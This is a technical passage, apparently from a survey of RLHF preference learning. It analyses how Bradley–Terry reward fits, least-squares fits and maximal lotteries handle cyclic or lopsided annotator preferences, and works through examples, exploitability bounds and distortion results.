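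| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | −0.597 | 1.003 |
| B over C | 2.197 | 1.195 | 1.003 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.597 | 1.003 |

The log-odds sum to about 3.0 round the loop, so the cyclic part is a third of that, or about 1.0, for each pair. The transitive and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares, 2.14 and 3.02, add to the total for the log-odds, 5.16. The cyclic part's share is 58%. Researchers can use this share as a diagnostic if they have good estimates for every pair.

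Data can have a cyclic part without containing a preference cycle, as Singh and Davidov point out. They consider three items with equally spaced scores, a gap of α between neighbors, and a cyclic flow of β that strengthens each item's lead over the next one down. Strong stochastic transitivity holds as long as β stays below half of α. The order of the majorities stays the same until β reaches twice α, and a cycle appears only beyond that point. If the flow runs the other way, against the neighboring leads, it produces a cycle once it exceeds α. The flow in the worked example runs this second way, with a size of 1.003 and a gap of 0.597. The variant in which 60% prefer A to C has a cyclic part of about 0.73 on every pair, though its majorities follow a single order.

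With four or more responses, the cyclic part is still unique, but more than one set of triangles can produce it. A flow round one triangle can equal a combination of flows round three others, so the decomposition does not always identify which three responses are responsible. Singh and Davidov look for the smallest set of triangles that accounts for the flow.

When some pairs have not been compared, a longer loop can be inconsistent even if no triangle is. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency the harmonic component and give the example of six items in a ring.

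### Two fits with one name

Both methods return one score per response, and both go by the name Bradley–Terry. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017), for example, converts observed preference rates to log-odds, solves the least-squares problem and presents the result as the Bradley–Terry version of its method. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, do something similar for leaderboards of language models. They let a flexible model estimate the preference probabilities for each prompt, then reduce these to scores by least squares and call the result a Bradley–Terry projection. They offer it alongside other scores, including average win rates. If the preferences really are Bradley–Terry, the least-squares scores and the maximum-likelihood scores coincide. Otherwise they generally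 differ:

| Pair | True probability | Maximum likelihood | Least squares on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.400 | 0.603 | 0.645 |
| A over C | 0.400 | 0.603 | 0.645 |
| B over C | 0.900 | 0.697 | 0.768 |

The errors are equal on the probability scale under the likelihood fit and on the log-odds scale under least squares. Least squares does not preserve win counts. It gives B 1.41 expected wins, compared with 1.3 in the data, and C 0.59, compared with 0.7.

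Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, explain the gap. If annotators reported the strength of each preference as a number, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the transitive part even with cycles present, provided all pairs were compared equally often. With win-or-lose choices, the likelihood measures closeness after the nonlinear logistic transformation, so a balanced design no longer guarantees this. Okahara and colleagues also object to Spearing and colleagues' definition of intransitivity as the distance, in log-odds, between the true probabilities and a fitted Bradley–Terry model, because the cycles distort the fitted model. In the worked example, the distances from the likelihood fit are 0.82, 1.36 and 0.82, although the cyclic part is the same on all three pairs.

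The two methods also treat lopsided pairs differently. Moving a preference from 90% to 99% adds only 0.09 to a win count but more than doubles the log-odds, from 2.2 to 4.6. A unanimous preference has infinite log-odds, and so does any pair that annotators have compared only once. Least squares therefore requires smoothed probability estimates, whereas maximum likelihood can use the raw choices. This is one practical reason why reward modelling mostly uses maximum likelihood.

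In the worked example, both methods give the order B, A, C. Whenever all pairs are compared equally often, the likelihood fit ranks responses by win count, because a higher score means more expected wins and the expected wins must equal the observed ones. Least squares ranks them by average log-odds. Under strong stochastic transitivity the two orders always agree, apart from ties, because a higher-placed response has at least as high a win count and average log-odds as a lower-placed one. They also tend to agree when all the majorities are narrow, because the log-odds are then close to twice the majority margin. The log-odds are 0.405 at 60% and 2.197 at 90%, while twice the margin is 0.4 and 1.6.

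The orders can differ outside these conditions, even without a preference cycle. Suppose 65% of annotators prefer E to D, 80% prefer E to F and 99% prefer D to F. The win counts are 1.45 for E, 1.34 for D and 0.21 for F, so maximum likelihood puts E first. The average log-odds are 0.67 for E, 1.33 for D and −1.99 for F, so least squares puts D first because of its near-unanimous win over F.

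## Which response the fit makes the winner

Without a drift penalty, the second stage puts all the weight on the response with the highest fitted score. Which response that is depends partly on annotators' preferences and partly on which pairs the developers showed them and how often.

### Average win rates set the order

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, consider data in which both responses in every comparison come independently from one distribution q. If q is uniform, annotators compare all pairs equally often. If developers sample two answers to a prompt from the same language model, q is that model's policy. Tang, Wang and Jin prove that the scores fitted to such data rank responses by their average win rate against an opponent drawn from q.

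The proof is short. Each pair has weight q(y)q(y′). At the best fit, y's expected wins equal its actual wins, with each pair multiplied by its weight. Every term in that equation contains the factor q(y), and dividing by it leaves

Σ q(y′) P(y preferred to y′) = Σ q(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The left side is y's average win rate against q. The right side is f(r(y)), where f(x) = Σ q(y′) σ(x − r(y′)). The function f is the same for every response, and it increases with x because σ does. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when its average win rate is higher.

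Both sums include y itself, since two independent draws can produce the same response. Such a pair adds half a win to each side of the equation, so removing these pairs from the data leaves the fit unchanged. With a uniform q and n responses, the average win rate is the win count plus one half, divided by n, so ranking responses by average win rate is the same as ranking them by win count.

Strong stochastic transitivity makes this order correct. Suppose W is a strict Condorcet winner and y is any other response. W does at least as well as y against every opponent, and W beats y by a majority while y only ties with itself. W's average win rate is therefore higher than y's for any q that gives every response some probability. The fit thus ranks W first, and the maximal lottery of the fitted matrix is the same as the population's.

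Weak stochastic transitivity does not guarantee that a higher-placed response has a higher average win rate, because a lower-placed response may do so much better against a particular opponent that its average is higher.

### A Condorcet winner lost without a cycle

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. The majorities follow the order A, B, C, and A is the Condorcet winner. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, A's win count is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, B's is 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 and C's is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. The fitted scores are about 0.44 for B, 0 for A and −0.89 for C, which give these predictions:

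| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.450 | 0.609 |
| A over C | 0.550 | 0.709 |
| B over C | 0.950 | 0.791 |

The maximal lottery of the true matrix always returns A, and that of the fitted matrix always returns B. The preferences here contain no cycle, so the error isn't a failure to return a mixture. The fit ranks B first because B beats C by such a large margin, even though C is the worst of the three and no sensible policy would produce it. Without C in the data, the fit would rank A above B. If developers draw responses from a distribution q, the fit ranks A first only when q gives C a probability below one ninth.

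This population belongs to a family that Bertrand and colleagues use to argue against the Elo rating, in which A beats both B and C with probability γ, and B beats C with probability δ. They computed the ratings over a grid of values and found a sizeable region where B outranks A. A's win count is 2γ and B's is 1 − γ + δ, so B comes first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. The 60–60–90 matrix lies in this region, since δ is 0.9 and 3γ − 1 is 0.8.

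In this family, A is certain to rank first once γ exceeds two thirds, because δ cannot exceed 1. The required probability rises with the number of responses, because a rival that loses to the Condorcet winner could still beat every other response every time. With n responses, the Condorcet winner is certain to rank first only if it beats each opponent with a probability above (n − 1)/n, which is 90% for ten responses and 99% for a hundred.

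The fit can also rank a Condorcet winner far below first. Suppose the first of ten responses beats each of the others 51% of the time, while the next eight tie with one another and beat the tenth 99% of the time. The first response has a win count of 4.59 and each of the eight has 4.98, so the Condorcet winner finishes ninth. When all pairs have equal weight, a Condorcet winner cannot finish last, because it wins more than half of its comparisons and the average response wins exactly half.

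Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), treat the fitted model as a voting rule and test it against standard axioms. One axiom, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rule to return any ranking that all the majorities agree with. Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and a wide class of similar models fail this axiom. Noothigattu and colleagues see a trade-off in which the model respects a strong preference on one pair by overriding a majority on another, and they do not regard their counterexamples as pathological. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that the counterexample to majority consistency relies on comparing some pairs more often than others. The 55–55–95 population shows that the failure can also occur when all pairs are compared equally often.

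Choosing B is defensible if a lopsided vote signals a large difference in quality, because B's 95% win over C may then be better evidence of quality than A's 55% win over B. But developers who compute a maximal lottery have adopted a criterion under which a response that beats every other must be chosen with certainty. By fitting scores first, they replace that criterion with the win count, usually without deciding to.

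### How the choice of pairs can pick the winner

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove monotonicity, which means that adding a verdict for A over B to the data never lowers A, or raises B, relative to any other response. But a developer who requests a comparison does not know which response will win. In the 55–55–95 population, the fitted model gives A a 71% chance of beating C, but the true figure is 55%. Extra comparisons of A and C therefore narrow A's lead over C, even though A wins most of them.

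The effect is clearest when the responses are equally strong. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, every response has a win count of 1, and all three scores are equal. Now suppose the developers never show A and C together. The two remaining comparisons form a chain from A to B to C, which the scores can match exactly. The log-odds of 0.405 for each step add up to 0.811, so the model predicts that 69% of annotators prefer A to C, although 60% actually prefer C to A.

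A wins because it is first in the chain. Leaving out the comparisons between A and B instead would make B the winner, and leaving out those between B and C would make C the winner. The developers don't have to omit a pair entirely. If annotators compare A and C 99 times for every 100 comparisons of each of the other pairs, A gets a slightly higher score than the others, and the maximal lottery of the fitted matrix puts all its weight on A.

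Hamilton and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Their theorem states that if score differences cannot reproduce the true log-odds, at least two comparison distributions lead to different fitted scores. The proof uses spanning trees, which are sets of pairs that connect all the responses without forming a loop:

1. On a tree, the fit matches every compared pair exactly. Set one response's score to zero, and find each other score by adding up the log-odds along the only path between them.
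2. If score differences cannot reproduce the log-odds, some two responses have two paths between them with different sums.
3. Choose one tree that contains the first path and another that contains the second. The fitted difference between the two responses is then different on the two trees.

Because the fitted scores vary continuously with the comparison distribution, the possible scores also include infinitely many intermediate values. The worked example, with majorities of 60%, 90% and 60% round the loop, has three spanning trees, one for each pair that developers could leave out:

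| Pair left out | Scores of A, B, C | Winner | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0, −0.41, −2.60 | A | A over C, 93% | 40% |
| A and B | 0, 2.60, 0.41 | B | B over A, 93% | 40% |
| B and C | 0, −0.41, 0.41 | C | C over B, 69% | 10% |

Any of the three can win, including C, which has the lowest win count and loses to B nine times out of ten.

The theorem is about scores, which can change without changing the winner. With three responses, strong stochastic transitivity ensures that the fit ranks a strict Condorcet winner first, apart from ties, under any comparison distribution that connects the responses. This isn't guaranteed with more responses. Tang and his co-authors give an example with five players whose win probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The only matches are 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5 and 3 against 5, all equally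 frequent. Player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time, but the fit gives player 3 a score of 4.60 and player 2 only 0.89, which implies that player 3 would beat player 2 about 98% of the time. Player 3 scores higher because it has a 99% win rate against player 5, while player 2 has only a 70% win rate against player 4, who is barely better than player 5. Player 1 still comes first, but if player 1 is removed, player 3 comes first even though player 2 is the Condorcet winner.

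Error bars do not show this error, because resampling measures the noise in the chosen comparisons and the error comes from which comparisons were chosen. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 matches and resampled them 100 times. The 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2's score and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3's.

In real comparison data, the two sides of a match are often not drawn independently. Tang and colleagues found a correlation between the two sides' ratings of 0.40 for online chess and 0.37 for Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. Because strong competitors tend to meet strong opponents, the win-rate theorem does not apply directly to these data. A response or model that faced harder opponents can rightly receive a higher score than one with a higher average win rate. When preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, however,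 no single adjustment for opponents' strength is correct.

### Data that come from the model in training

In language-model training, the policy that generated the responses usually determines the comparison distribution. Munos and colleagues analyze the case where developers draw both responses from a policy π. They show that the best Bradley–Terry model exactly reproduces each response's average win rate against π, which is the equation behind the win-rate theorem. They also prove that if this model gets any pair wrong, another policy with the same possible responses would have produced a different reward function.

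The argument starts with a fitted model that is wrong about y against z, then changes the policy to give z more probability and halve the probability of every other response. The old model matched y's average win rate against π, but it does not match y's average against the new policy, which produces z more often. A model fitted to data from the new policy must match that win rate, so its rewards must differ. Unlike the spanning-tree proof, which relies on leaving most pairs out, this argument keeps every pair in the data and changes only the frequencies.

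This matters when developers work in rounds, collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model, training the policy on it and then collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses. Suppose that in the worked example each round moves 80% of the policy onto the previous winner and leaves 10% on each of the other two responses. The average win rates are then:

| Policy that wrote the responses | A | B | C | Highest score |
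|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly B | 57% | 53% | 19% | A |
| mostly A | 50% | 46% | 54% | C |
| mostly C | 43% | 81% | 47% | B |

A policy that starts mostly on B moves to A, then to C, then back to B, and keeps rotating in this order. Each reward model correctly gives the highest score to the response that does best against the current policy, but training on that model changes the policy, so the scores become out of date. Pooling the data from the three rounds stops the rotation. Each pair then has the same total weight, and the fit ranks B first, as it does when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

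Sampling the compared responses from the true maximal lottery does not help either. Each of the three responses wins exactly half the time against that lottery, so a reward model fitted to the data gives them all the same score. Training on equal scores would not move a policy away from the lottery, but it also would not bring the policy back if it drifted. In a finite dataset, sampling noise would decide which response scores highest.

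Without a cycle, repeated rounds can correct an early mistake. In the 55–55–95 population, the first reward model ranks B first, and training on it makes C rare. Once C's share falls below one ninth, the next reward model ranks A first, and A stays there. Only a Condorcet winner can stay first once the policy concentrates on it, because every other response loses to something. The rounds may still fail to reach the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats B, C and D only 51% of the time, while B, C and D beat one another in a loop with 90% majorities. When the policy concentrates on B, C or D, the next reward model ranks first the response that beats it by the largest majority, which is never A.

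Munos and colleagues conclude that a reward model from one round does not carry over to the next, so developers have to relearn it completely. A model that takes both responses as input directly estimates the probability that one is preferred to the other. With unlimited data and enough capacity, the probabilities it learns do not depend on how developers chose the pairs. Developers can keep such a model and train it further on new comparisons. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, its accuracy still varies with how many comparisons cover each region.

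### When each pair has a single label

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if reward learning can fail to give the highest reward to a response that a majority prefers to every other. To answer this, they assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt, since a second label would double the cost of annotation and developers usually pay for only one. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and the labels may form cycles.

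Under this assumption, every observed preference probability is 0 or 1, so a response's win count is the number of opponents it beats. A response that beats all n − 1 others has n − 1 wins, and every other response has at most n − 2 because it lost to that one. Since all pairs have equal weight, the fit ranks responses by win count, so the unbeaten response comes first. Xiao and colleagues conclude that reward learning finds a Condorcet winner whenever the labels contain one.

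The proof has a technical gap. It sets the derivatives of the loss to zero, which requires finite scores, but an unbeaten response has no finite score, as Noothigattu and colleagues also note. A standard repair closes the gap without changing the conclusion. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, adds a small number ε of wins to each side of every compared pair and proves that a unique finite fit then exists if the comparisons connect all the items. With one label per pair, every pair now has a total of 1 + 2ε wins, so the weights remain equal. Every response's win count rises by the same amount, so the unbeaten response still comes first.

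The requirement that every pair has a label is more restrictive. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of having annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons and covers every pair. But an annotator who ranks the whole list cannot produce a cycle, and the winner is then that annotator's favorite. In datasets with only two responses per prompt, the theorem implies only that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. When only some pairs have labels, even the smoothing method can change the order. Yan describes an earlier method that adds ε to all pairs, including those never compared. In an example with four items, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 swaps second and third place. Yan's version kept the same order for every value tried between 0.001 and 2.

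A larger limitation is that the theorem concerns the Condorcet winner of the labels, and one label per pair is a small sample of the population. In the 55–55–95 population, if three annotators each judge one pair independently, the possible results are:

| Result of the three labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| A beats both others | 30% |
| B beats both others | 43% |
| C beats both others | 2% |
| The labels form a loop | 25% |

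The Condorcet winner in the population also wins in the labels less than a third of the time, and B is more likely to win than A. With nine responses, a response that beats each rival 55% of the time would win all eight of its comparisons in fewer than 1% of datasets.

A reward network also combines evidence across prompts. Suppose many prompts offer the same kind of choice between A, B and C, each with one label per pair. On any single prompt, the preferred response in each pair wins 100% of the labels, but a network that learns the pattern common to the prompts fits the combined frequencies of 55%, 55% and 95%. Its scores then follow the population's win counts and favor B. Developers use a network so that it generalizes, but the theorem's guarantee for the labels' winner holds only if the network can score each prompt's responses separately.

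Xiao and colleagues call the result "largely incidental", a by-product of annotation budgets. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they propose replacing each pair's labels with the majority verdict before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by the number of majorities they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, and a Condorcet winner always comes first. In the 55–55–95 population, A wins two majorities, B one and C none. When opinion is close, this method needs many labels. For a 55% preference, developers need roughly 270 annotators on the pair before the majority falls on the correct side 95% of the time. The fit also still removes cycles. In a three-way cycle each response wins one majority, so all three scores are equal, and the fitted matrix is the same whether the majorities are 51% or 99%.

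## What the equilibrium computed from a fitted matrix costs

Without a drift penalty, the second stage returns the response with the highest fitted score. The harm from the fit depends on how often people would actually prefer a different response.

### What the game adds to the scores

In a Bradley–Terry matrix, the response with the highest score is the best reply to every opponent, so an exact equilibrium solver only has to find that response.

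*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games whose payoff can be any function of the preference probability. If the payoff is the log-odds and preferences are Bradley–Terry, the first player receives r(y) − r(y′). That player can't influence r(y′), so they maximize the average of r(y), which is the usual RLHF objective.

Reward maximization and the preference game can choose different policies when the set of allowed policies is restricted. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose scores are 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69), where the Bradley–Terry probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the policy must give the first response twice the probability of the second. The mixture of 2/3 and 1/3 on these two has an average score of 0.73, so reward maximization picks it over the third response. But annotators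 prefer the third response to this mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99. The second response's high score raises the mixture's average reward a lot, but its win rate can't exceed 100%. The third response's win rate against the mixture is only half a percentage point above 50%, but the disagreement arises without any cycle or fitting error.

### Mixtures that come from the penalty

The usual drift penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, typically the language model before preference training, multiplied by a weight τ. Halpern and colleagues give the policy that maximizes reward under this penalty:

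π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ).

Every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, so the output is mixed even though the scores cannot express a cycle. In the worked example, the fitted scores of about 0 for A, 0.417 for B and −0.417 for C give these policies:

| Reference policy | τ | A | B | C | Best opponent's true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 1 | 31% | 48% | 21% | 55% |
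| one third each | 0.1 | 2% | 98% | under 1% | 60% |
| 90% C, 5% each A and B | 1 | 7% | 11% | 82% | 82% |

The shares change with the reference policy and the penalty even when people's preferences stay the same. If the fitted matrix were the true one, there would be no cycle and B would be the Condorcet winner, but the penalized policy would have exactly the same shares. A varied output is therefore not evidence that training has picked up a cycle.

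*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when no response has a majority over all the others, the equilibrium has to mix even if the penalty is zero. Weakening the penalty therefore separates mixing caused by a cycle from mixing caused by the penalty. In the worked example, as τ shrinks, the penalized equilibrium approaches the lottery of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 on the true matrix but approaches B alone on the fitted matrix.

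The penalty can still happen to make the policy lose less often to its best opponent. The policy in the first row loses to its best opponent 55% of the time, which is less often than B alone does. The policy in the third row does much worse because the reference policy favors C, which loses badly to B.

### The loss in true win rate

The exploitability of a policy is how far the best opponent's true win rate against it exceeds one half. As with the lottery itself, checking single responses is enough. In the worked example, the solver returns B, which loses to A 60% of the time and to C 10% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.1. The true maximal lottery has an exploitability of 0. Some papers report the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability, or 0.2 for B.

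No single response has a lower exploitability than B. A's is also 0.1, because C beats it 60% of the time, and C's is 0.4. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fit therefore ranks one of the two best single responses first, and B's exploitability comes entirely from not mixing. If the developers leave out the comparisons between B and C, the fit ranks C first and exploitability rises to 0.4. In the 55–55–95 population, which has a Condorcet winner and needs no mixing, returning B instead of A raises exploitability by 0.05.

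A simple bound relates this loss to the quality of the fit. Let δ be the largest difference between a fitted probability and the true one, and let p be an equilibrium of the fitted matrix.

1. On the fitted matrix, no response y wins more than half the time on average against p, because p is an equilibrium there.
2. The true average win rate of y against p uses the same weights, and each probability in it differs from the fitted one by at most δ. The average therefore differs by at most δ.
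3. So no response truly wins more than 1/2 + δ of the time against p, and the exploitability of p is at most δ.

In the worked example, δ is 0.203, but the exploitability is only 0.1. The fitted matrix gives A a 39.7% chance against B, so correcting the first 0.103 of the error brings A level with B, and only the remaining 0.1 is exploitable.

The bound is exact when the model predicts ties. In the cycle with three 60% majorities, the fitted scores are equal, every prediction is off by 0.1, and any single response loses to one of the other two 60% of the time. If the three majorities were unanimous, the fitted scores would still be equal, but any response the solver picked would lose every comparison with one of the others, so its exploitability would be 0.5, the highest possible value.

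Large errors in the fitted matrix can also be harmless. Shi and colleagues' results imply that, if there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium selects it whenever the fitted matrix puts each majority on the correct side of 50%.

### When only the average error is known

A language model can produce so many responses that nobody can check the largest error in a fitted matrix. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, prove a bound that uses an average error instead. Their method, Best-of-Nash, keeps the language model's weights fixed. It draws N responses from the reference policy, uses a preference model to estimate the preference probability for every pair, and computes the equilibrium of that small matrix. The equilibrium is a lottery over the N responses, and the method draws its answer from that lottery.

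The bound on the duality gap depends on the error ε and the coverage C. The error is the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true probabilities when both responses come from the reference policy. The coverage measures how far any policy could concentrate on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. For a finite list of responses, C is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If N is at least 4 log(2/ε) × C, the duality gap is at most 3εC.

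The factor C arises because exploitability depends on the error on pairs formed by the computed lottery and its best opponent, while ε averages the error over pairs from the reference policy. Hosseini and colleagues reweight the pairs and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the first error by εC. Doubling this bounds the duality gap, and the rest of the factor 3 allows for a best opponent that the N samples missed.

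In the worked example with a uniform reference policy, the coverage constant C is 3. The error is 0.203 for the six ordered pairs of different responses and zero for the three pairs of a response with itself, so ε is 0.203 × √(6/9), or about 0.166. The bound on the duality gap is 1.49, which is uninformative because a duality gap cannot exceed 1. The actual gap is 0.2. Real language models have far higher coverage constants, because some responses have a probability below one in a million. The theorem is more useful for showing how the gap grows than for estimating its size.

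Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth by more than a constant factor. They take K equally likely responses and an estimated matrix in which the first response beats each of the others with probability 1/2 + d, while the others tie. Two populations are equally far from this matrix. They differ only in how often people prefer the first response to the second:

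- In one population, the probability is 1/2 + 3d, so the first response is the right choice.
- In the other, it is 1/2 − d, so the second response beats the first and ties with the rest.

An algorithm that has only the estimated matrix must act the same way in both populations. If it gives the first response probability p, its duality gap is at least 2(1 − p)d in one population and 2pd in the other. The larger of these bounds is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal d, so for any p the gap is at least d = εC/(2√2) in at least one population. The proof requires ε to be at most √2/(3K).

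The estimated matrix in this proof is a Bradley–Terry matrix that gives the first response a positive score and the others zero. An exact solver puts all its weight on the first response, so its gap in the second population is 2d. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to data from the second population would lead to the same mistake if there are five or more responses and every pair is compared equally often, because the first response still has the highest win count and would be ranked first.

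These bounds treat the error as given. More comparisons reduce only the part of the error that comes from sampling noise, not the distance between the closest Bradley–Terry matrix and the true one. In the worked example, the error on every pair would still be 0.203 with a million annotators. Drawing more than 30 candidate responses wouldn't help either, because 30 already satisfy the condition on N and the bound stays at 3εC. The error can reach zero only if the model class contains the true matrix.

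Hosseini and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on reward-based methods, where the best achievable loss grows only with the square root of a coverage constant. They conclude that poor coverage increases the loss more when preferences are general. However, the reward-based result measures loss in a true reward, so it assumes that one score per response describes people's preferences.

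They also ran a test that shows how little a mixed equilibrium may add on ordinary data. Using one pairwise preference model and 64 sampled responses per prompt, they compared Best-of-Nash with simply choosing the response that has the highest win count. A language model judged the results against reference answers from each dataset:

| Dataset | Best-of-Nash | Highest win count |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 73.5% | 72.5% |
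| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 48.8% | 45.7% |

In 73.8% of the sampled sets, the response with the highest win count was also the Condorcet winner of the model's matrix, so both methods returned the same response. With 100 prompts per dataset, differences this small may be noise. The test also used a fixed opponent, whereas exploitability is measured against the opponent that does best against the policy. A policy could therefore do well here and still lose badly to some other response.

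### A small change in who answers

A small change in the population can also abruptly change the fitted winner. Munos and colleagues describe three types of annotators and three responses. Each type has a preference on one pair and is indifferent on the other two. Type 1 always prefers the second response to the first, type 2 the first to the third, and type 3 the third to the second, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

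Let type 1 make up 1/3 − e of the population and let the other types share the rest equally. The win counts are 1 + 0.75e for the first response, 1 − 0.75e for the second and 1 for the third. The fit ranks the first response highest if e is positive and the second if e is negative. The maximal lottery gives the first and second responses 1/3 + e/2 each and the third 1/3 − e. At 0.03 on either side, the results are:

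| | e = 0.03 | e = −0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of type 1 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| Maximal lottery | 34.8%, 34.8%, 30.3% | 31.8%, 31.8%, 36.3% |
| Reward optimum | first response only | second response only |
| Exploitability of the reward optimum | 0.152 | 0.159 |

As type 1's share rises by six percentage points, the lottery moves six points of probability to the third response, while reward maximization moves all its weight from the first response to the second. The fitted scores before and after the change are close to −0.03, 0 and 0.03, so the model predicts nearly even votes on every pair, although about two thirds of annotators favor one side of each pair. If type 1 made up exactly one third of the population, its share in a random sample of 250 annotators would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so reward maximization's choice could depend on who was sampled.

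Munos and colleagues argue that the near-uniform lottery reflects the diversity of these annotators better than a single response does. They also note that it changes smoothly with the population, but this holds only while the preferences form a cycle. With just two responses, the maximal lottery also switches completely from one to the other when support for one passes 50%. This switch matters little, because near 50% either response loses to the other by very little. More generally, the bound above implies that if no preference probability changes by more than δ, the old lottery has an exploitability of at most δ in the new population. In the three-type example, the reward optimum has an exploitability of about 0.15 on both sides of its jump.

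### The cost in average benefit

Exploitability measures how often people would prefer something else, but not how much better off they would be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in average utility. The welfare argument for the maximal lottery rests on their result. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Each user therefore follows their own Bradley–Terry model, and β sets how sharply their choices depend on utility. At β = 5, a user whose utilities for two responses are 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

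Distortion is their name for the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the one a method delivers. For the maximal lottery, with unlimited data, it equals

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The response that a fitted Bradley–Terry model scores highest has a distortion of at most D² and, for large β, at least about β. At β = 5, D is about 2.5 and D² about 6.4. At β = 10, they are about 5 and 25. Gölz and colleagues do not determine where the true value lies in this range. They point out that the same bounds apply to leaderboards that rank language models by fitted Bradley–Terry scores.

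The proof for the lottery uses one step, which bounds the logistic curve between two straight lines over the relevant range. The win rate of x over y, minus one half, is then at most β × (L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y)), where U is average utility, L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. The lottery wins at least half the time against every opponent, so the expression in brackets cannot be negative when x is the lottery and y is the policy with the highest average utility. That policy's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ = D times the lottery's. The top-scored response only has the highest average win rate against the responses in the data, so it may lose to the best policy. Its proof uses the straight-line bounds twice, which squares the factor.

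No method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee less than D, because votes don't record how strongly people prefer a response. A small minority may care a great deal about one response while everyone else slightly prefers the others, in proportions that split every vote evenly. It is then impossible to tell from the votes which response has the highest average utility.

The difference between the methods becomes much larger when the policy must stay near a reference policy. The maximal lottery, computed among the policies within the limit, keeps its guarantee of D. The distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with β. The following case, with β = 5, uses Gölz and colleagues' construction:

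| | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose 99% of the responses that annotators see are Z, and X and Y make up half a percent each. Almost every comparison involves Z, which loses to Y 3.6% of the time and to X only 3.2% of the time. The fitted model therefore scores Y above X, although 71% of users prefer X to Y. This does no harm if the policy can choose Z. But if the reference policy hardly ever produces Z, a limit on drift from it can restrict the trained policy to X and Y. Reward maximization then favors Y, which gives less than a sixth of the average utility of X. At β = 10, with a utility of 0.1 for X and a minority of one user in 5,000, X's average utility is about 500 times Y's, though the comparisons must be even more heavily concentrated on Z for the model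 to score Y above X.

The majorities in this case follow the order Z, X, Y with no cycle, so the loss comes from the Bradley–Terry form. The loss also requires annotators to see responses very different from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether the exponential loss can occur when the two distributions match, as they roughly do when developers collect comparisons of the reference policy's own answers. If developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of independently, the distortion of reward learning can be unbounded, even for a fixed β.

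These guarantees do not cover the worked example, where the probabilities around the three-way loop add up to 210%. If every user follows a Bradley–Terry model, the sum around any three-way loop is less than 200% for each user, and so also for the average over users. The measure also assumes that one person's utility of 0.5 counts the same as another's, which no set of comparisons can confirm.

### How the payoff scale changes the lottery

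Even with the true matrix, the equilibrium depends on whether the payoffs are win probabilities or log-odds. Nash learning from human feedback uses win probabilities. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes General Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on the log-odds from a preference model that can express cycles. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the log-odds stay within a fixed range, the average of the policies over T rounds approaches the equilibrium of the log-odds game, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

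In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the payoff between the other two. With the worked example's log-odds as payoffs, A's share is 2.197/3.008, or 0.730. Compared with other payoffs, this gives:

| Payoff | A | B | C | Exploitability in true win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of each majority vote only | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.100 |
| Win probability | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
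| Log-odds | 0.730 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
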